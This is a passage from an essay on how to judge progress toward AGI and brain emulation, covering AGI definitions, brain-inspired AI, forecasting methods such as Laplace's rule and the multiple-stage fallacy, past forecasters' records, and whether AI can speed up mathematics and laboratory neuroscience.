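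Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI reviewer can judge research better than an agent can do it, the reviewer's scores could serve as the reward in training. The reviewer agreed with the experts on both papers, but both deserved rejection, so a program that always printed "reject" would have agreed too. Someone has to show that the reviewer can recognise good work before its scores are used in training.

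### What the forecasters mean by AGI

DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both expect AGI soon, but they define it differently. The Free Press Journal article *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects it within two to three years. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

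Legg forecasts something easier that he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported that he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

A system could meet Legg's definition and still fail Hassabis's test by a wide margin, because almost nobody could pass that test. The test is also open-ended in the same way as the tasks the CRUX agents failed. Nobody in 1911 had a checker for general relativity, and Einstein had to decide that gravity and acceleration should be considered together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extraordinary evidence about reasoning, but it answered a question Riemann had already posed.

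OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in a third way, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, unreliable agents and clumsy robots are serious shortcomings. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers disagree even about the term's two components, intelligence and generality. The same model can look close to AGI or far from it, depending on whether the judge expects it to match a typical person's abilities, produce a physicist's best idea or do a plumber's daily work.

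### Does AI need brain science now?

Zador and colleagues accept that present methods may keep producing gains. But they claim that the gaps in physical skill, learning and efficiency come from the architecture of current systems, and that scaling alone is unlikely to close them. They recommend borrowing solutions from brains, which evolved to solve these problems.

For learning, the roadmap proposes copying the brain's division of labour. The hippocampus stores a single event quickly, while the cortex learns slowly from many events, and replaying memories during sleep gradually transfers knowledge from the hippocampus to the cortex. Because the two stores are separate, a person can learn something new today without losing what they learned last year. Chemicals such as dopamine also influence when and how much the brain learns. For robots, the roadmap recommends designing the body and controller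 together, with fast reflexes at the bottom and slower planning above, as in the spinal cord and cortex. For efficiency, it recommends chips whose circuits are active only when a signal arrives.

The best argument for this programme extends Kurzweil's point about the small genome. If a genome that small can produce a brain that learns quickly from little data, a compact method of efficient learning must exist. AI researchers do not have that method, and the brain is the obvious place to look for it.

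But the brain's solution may not be the only one. Dreyfus, Allen and Greaves, and Marcus also identified real gaps and thought that current methods could not close them, but engineers later closed several by training larger networks on more data and giving them better rewards. This record should lower confidence in the next such claim, though it cannot show that the claim is false. The walking robots and racing drones should lower confidence too, since they are progress on the problem that the roadmap says requires brain science.

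Some of the principles that AI is supposed to borrow from the brain are also not fully settled. The roadmap acknowledges that neuroscientists still dispute the evidence for predictive coding, the theory that each level of the cortex predicts its input and passes on only the errors. Its timetable also looks optimistic. It calls a coarse-grained model of the mouse brain feasible within five years, but no one has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the fly models still cannot keep their balance. Leaving out detail would make the mouse model easier to build, but would also remove much of what AI engineers were supposed to learn from it.

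The roadmap makes a good case that brain science could be useful to AI, but not that AI needs it. An engineer could test the stronger claim by building a system with separate fast and slow memories and comparing it with an ordinary one trained on the same data with the same computing power. The claim would gain real support if the brainlike system kept learning for months without forgetting and no adjustment to the ordinary system let it do the same. The shared benchmarks of continual learning that the roadmap calls for would be a first step toward such a test.

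## How to judge progress on an unsolved problem

Researchers could test whether AI needs brain science, but they haven't agreed on how, and most claims about progress on brains and AI also lack an agreed test. Nobody knows how far away the solution to an unsolved problem is, so people rely on signs such as a striking demonstration, a rising curve or an expert's predicted date, all of which have misled them before. Several tests can help people judge progress, though each has a weakness.

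### Tests for a single result

An objection is much easier to judge if the people who hold it say in advance what result would remove it. Almost no evidence can disprove "implants don't last", because someone can always ask for another year. A testable version would be "fewer than half of patients will still control a computer through the same implant after ten years".

Mathematicians can make such conditions very precise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed matrix in a moment, even though finding one may be extremely hard.

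A condition fixed in advance can still be the wrong one, because strict rules can keep a question open after the doubt behind it has gone. In Mantic's forecasting question *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, a solution counts only if a peer-reviewed journal of a certain standing publishes it, the article credits an AI system, and nobody shows it to be wrong within six months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't meet those conditions until long after Lean accepted it.

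The measure also has to match the goal. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these were reclassified because somebody found or verified a solution that was already years old, so the count doesn't measure only new mathematics.

It also helps to know how many attempts failed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, but success rates depend on how hard the chosen problems are, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse.

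Measures closer to the goal are often slower to show progress or more subjective. Epoch AI had to rely on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by importance, according to its *About FrontierMath*. For a visual implant, the obvious measure is how many blind people can find their way around with it, but that number may stay at zero through years of useful work. Researchers therefore need intermediate measures, such as the number of electrodes, and evidence that improving them brings the goal closer.

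A control that should fail, such as a model of a fly's brain with shuffled wiring, can show whether the supposed cause made any difference. The control has to be hard to beat, though, because almost any controller looks good beside a random network. General AI has no obvious control, but one could give a model a mix of true and false conjectures and count how many false ones it marks as proved.

Everyday use is usually better evidence than a demonstration, because it includes the bad days. But sales are a poor substitute for long-term results. The American company Second Sight sold its Argus II retinal implant to about 350 blind people in the 2010s, then ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it, leaving some users with implants that nobody would repair. Low use doesn't prove that a device doesn't work either, because the reason may be its price or slow regulatory approval.

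Finally, an extrapolation makes sense only if the remaining distance and the rate of progress are measured in the same unit. AI Impacts found that Allen and Greaves's essay lacked such a unit. OpenAI's engineers had one, prediction error, when they trained GPT-4. They fitted a curve to the errors of smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and used it to predict GPT-4's final error accurately. But the curve did not predict which jobs the model would be able to do. Kurzweil's curve for scanning resolution had a worse version of this problem, because nobody knows how much a given gain in resolution adds to our understanding of the brain.

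### First steps and moving goalposts

Optimists often treat an early success as the first step on a known path to the final goal. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, illustrates it with a climber who has no reason to think that continuing up the hill will lead to the sky. Even after an early success, there may be a serious problem ahead that nobody has noticed.

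The warning is sound, but the conclusions both men drew from their scepticism have held up poorly. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program could translate well without human help, citing the sentence "The box was in the pen". To see that a toy box is in a playpen, not a writing pen, a translator has to know the usual sizes of these things, and he thought no program would. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that there was "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI". Later that year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the deep-learning boom that led to today's models.

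Pointing out the fallacy shows only that an early success doesn't guarantee a later one. The early success is progress if the same method could deal with what comes next. Speech decoders improved when researchers collected more labelled recordings, so it was reasonable to expect more recordings to reduce the errors further. That improvement gave no good reason to expect decoders to read unspoken thoughts, because nobody can make the labels for those. A fly model that walks with a ready-made controller is like Dreyfus's climber, because improving the controller would not bring anyone closer to a brain that can walk without it.

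Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of replacing a test as soon as a machine passes it, though there is sometimes a good reason to replace one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996, he told The New York Times that he had been wrong to think chess required thought. This was an honest way to give up a test, because he admitted which of his beliefs had failed.

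Optimists also change the standard for success, usually by making it easier to meet. Eon announced a "real uploaded animal" but within weeks was describing it as an "embodied model". Someone who reads only the later description might think the company had done what it announced.

*Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, a blog post from the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, lists the ways people will explain away AI's mathematics. Writing the excuses down early makes it harder to invent new ones later. But a predictable objection can still be correct, and it is too easy to dismiss one because it was on the list.

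### Lakatos and Laudan on research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it was a mistake to judge a theory by a single result, since scientists can nearly always save it by changing a secondary assumption. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he proposed judging the whole series of changes. A research programme has a hard core, which its supporters won't give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they will adjust. It is degenerating if the adjustments only account for failures after the event, and progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did.

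Models built from the fly's connectome partly pass this test. Experiments mostly confirmed the predictions Shiu's model made about feeding, whereas Minnick and colleagues' correction to the sense of smell only explained a failure. The model flies still fall over, but the programme will have advanced in Lakatos's sense if biologists confirm the 2% threshold for pathways in living flies.

The same test applies to sceptics. If they move their objection to neural networks from chess to conversation to mathematics, each time after machines have caught up, their position looks degenerating. Marcus's complaint that networks could not be fully trusted has held up better.

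Lakatos's test is better for writing history than for deciding what to do next. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and neural networks did so after years of neglect in the 1970s. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the test can never show that a scientist should give up.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan measured progress by the problems a research tradition solves, weighted by importance, minus the difficulties it creates or leaves unexplained. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most so far, but may reasonably work on one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still small. On this view, a funder can support brain emulation because of its recent results without believing that anyone has emulated a brain. However, there is no agreed way to set the weights, such as how much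 reproducing a fly's reflex should count compared with reproducing a mouse's memory.

### Six obstacles and a second route

Many arguments for pessimism list everything that has to go right. Suppose copying a mouse's brain requires removing six obstacles, each with a 70% chance of falling by a certain date, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all six fall is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

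Now suppose there is a second, independent way to reach the same goal, with a 30% chance of working by that date. The project fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.38, or 38%

One moderately promising alternative more than triples the chance of success, so a list of obstacles to only one route is a weak argument. Allen and Greaves's case against AGI lost much of its force in this way.

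The least realistic assumption is usually that the obstacles are independent. AI that speeds up laboratory work, for example, would help with several at once. Suppose there is an even chance of getting such AI, and that each obstacle has a 90% chance of being overcome with it and a 50% chance without it. Each obstacle's overall chance is still 70%, but the chance of overcoming all six rises to 27%. If the obstacles were so closely linked that either all or none of them would be overcome, it would be 70%.

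The second route may depend on the same AI. If the second route's chance of success is 50% with the AI and 10% without it, the average is still 30%, but the route now tends to fail when the first one fails, so it is less useful as a backup.

| Assumption | All six obstacles fall | Success by either route |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is independent | 12% | 38% |
| The six obstacles depend partly on the same AI | 27% | 49% |
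| Both routes depend partly on the same AI | 27% | 44% |
| The six obstacles fall or stand together | 70% | 79% |

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, his essay on the subject, uses the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

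Yudkowsky identifies three errors. The first is forgetting that the probability of each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones. In the example with shared AI, the sixth obstacle has an 88% chance of being overcome once the other five have been, because overcoming those five is evidence that the AI arrived. The second error is leaving out alternative routes. The third is avoiding extreme probabilities, which makes any outcome look unlikely if the list of stages is long enough. If each of the six obstacles had a 95% chance of being overcome, there would be a 74% chance of overcoming all six, but few people would be comfortable writing down 95% six times.

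These are errors in the numbers people put in, not in the multiplication. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* calls the fallacy "purported". Yudkowsky's worst example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chances that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Several readers complained that Yudkowsky had not shown which of the errors Kaufman had made. One, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

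*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same trick in the other direction. Someone who lists ten routes to a goal and gives each a 7% chance gets a 52% chance that at least one works, if the routes are independent. An optimist who can always think of another route should therefore say what each one requires and whether they all require the same thing.

### What seventy years of failure are worth

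Instead of listing obstacles, one can ask how long people have been trying. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a run of trials when one starts with no idea how likely it is. After n failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI research began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. If we count each of the 70 years since then as a failed attempt to build AGI, the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20 ÷ 91, or about 22%.

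The rule uses so little information that it can give odd answers. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for only 40 years, so the rule gives a 33% chance that somebody will emulate the worm in the next 20. The worm looks like the easier problem only because people have been failing at it for less time.

Tom Davidson examined this approach in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He objected that Laplace's rule makes success in the first year as likely as failure, which is absurd for a project as ambitious as AGI. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based partly on how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. He also argued that years are a poor unit, because a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and many thousands do now. Some versions of his calculation therefore use research effort instead,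 and others use computing power.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. If research effort has doubled every ten years since 1956 and continues to do so, researchers will do three times as much work in the next 20 years as in the past 70. The table shows the chance of success in those 20 years if a trial is a calendar year, and if it is the average amount of work done per year over the past 70 years.

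| What counts as a trial | First trial has a 1 in 2 chance | First trial has a 1 in 300 chance |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 22% | 5% |
| A fixed amount of research | 75% | 36% |

The same history of failure therefore supports anything from 5% to 75%. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could change. For AGI, that evidence now matters far more than the starting point, but the starting point still matters a good deal for whole-brain emulation, where there is less direct evidence.

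### The record of the forecasters

People have been making forecasts about AI for almost as long as the field has existed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat the world champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut suggested that the board game Go might take computers another hundred years. The table lists both forecasts alongside some by people who worked on brains and implants.

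| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: machines can't translate well unaided | No date | Machines now do so routinely |
| Hut, 1997: Go may hold out for a century | About 2097 | AlphaGo beat a leading champion in 2016 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a machine will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Models have passed short versions |
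| Watts, cited by Kurzweil in 2005: a meaningful understanding of brain function | About 2025 | Only for some small circuits |
| Markram, 2009: a human brain built in a computer | 2019 | Nobody has built one |
| Musk, 2017: a Neuralink product for severe brain injuries on the market | 2021 | The pivotal trial is about to begin |

Optimists about AI were often decades too early, and some sceptics then overcorrected. Sceptics have done much better on brain simulation. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project as badly conceived, well before the project fell short. Forecasts about implants have been too early by years rather than decades. In 2019, Musk hoped to put a Neuralink device in a person by the end of 2020, and the company did so in January 2024.

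Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 shows why a forecast's reasoning matters as well as its date. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on his forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that require much longer conversations. Even if he wins, language models will have passed the test without the detailed knowledge of the brain on which he based the forecast. Getting the date right would therefore be little reason to trust his forecast that people will upload their minds by the end of the 2030s, which still depends on that knowledge.

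A table of famous forecasts is a biased sample, because people remember the worst ones. For *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were similar to amateurs'. Expert forecasts can also change quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey they gave the same odds for 2047.

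Descriptions of the present can go out of date just as fast. Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the hardest problems as out of reach, including the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, one of which was the Riemann hypothesis. Both statements were reasonable summaries of what AI had done, but a reader who took them as forecasts would have been badly wrong.

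The latest forecasts for brain emulation will be easier to check if somebody sets the criteria now. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish could be three to eight years away, and an emulation of a human brain "likely a few decades". It gave no test for whether a model counts as an emulation. Its estimate for a human brain is compatible with the claim by Paul Allen, one of the institute's founders, that nobody would have emulated one by 2045.

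### Why mathematics moved first

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, about a sixteenth of the new rate. Mentions measure fame rather than difficulty or importance, but it is hard to see how that could explain so large a jump.

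Attempts to solve mathematical problems are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. A company can afford to fail on nine problems out of ten at that price, but no laboratory could run 4,000 experiments on living brains in the hope that 372 would work.

In mathematics, it is also easy to find out whether an attempt has succeeded. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports the economist Mihai Codreanu's comparison between checking a proof, which a program can do using formal rules, and checking a prediction about a protein, which requires somebody to make the protein and test it in a living system. Even mathematics needs some human checking. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, but Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet confirmed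 that the formal statements matched the original problems.

AI can therefore speed up work in biology as well as mathematics when attempts are easy to make and quick to check. It sped up the tracing of neurons because programs could learn from thousands of checked examples. Measuring the strength of a synapse in a living animal is harder to speed up because each attempt is difficult and the result can't be checked quickly.

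### Can AI speed up the experiments?

The best evidence so far on this question comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, who analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would allow about a fifth more work. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

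These are scientists' own estimates, and the online panels that supplied them may have included too many keen AI users. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Other companies' studies have similar findings. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for physical tasks. In Anthropic's economic model, present AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they describe fields that need few laboratories. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports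 that 98% of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covered people enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their near-unanimity is not very surprising.

A standard formula shows how much the physical work matters. If AI cannot shorten a share w of a project and makes the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

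If surgery, training animals and recording take up half the time of a neuroscience project, making everything else ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.8. Even if everything else took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

The formula leaves out the choice of better experiments. If one experiment in ten gives a useful result, and AI helps a laboratory choose so that two in ten do, the number of useful results doubles without any experiment running faster. Researchers can use a model such as Wang and colleagues' to test thousands of images on simulated neurons, then show only the most informative to a mouse. A longer backlog of hypotheses is not a problem if somebody can tell which to test first. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI's ideas. Codreanu and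 colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions. This could offset some of the gain if, as Allen and Greaves argued, brain science depends on ideas nobody expected.

AI could also reduce w itself by running the laboratory. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation in physical laboratories is so far limited mainly to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive, but money can solve part of the problem.

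Money and AI can do little to shorten some experiments. Animals have to grow up, and testing whether an implant lasts ten years takes ten years. Engineers can speed up corrosion by soaking an electrode in hot salt water, but this does not reproduce a living brain's reaction to the electrode. Data collection ought to speed up sooner for synapses than for durability, because the measurements Kording and colleagues want consist of many similar experiments on small pieces of tissue, which a robot might learn to repeat. If AI is speeding up brain science, the number of synapses that laboratories measure and then image each year should be among the first figures to rise.
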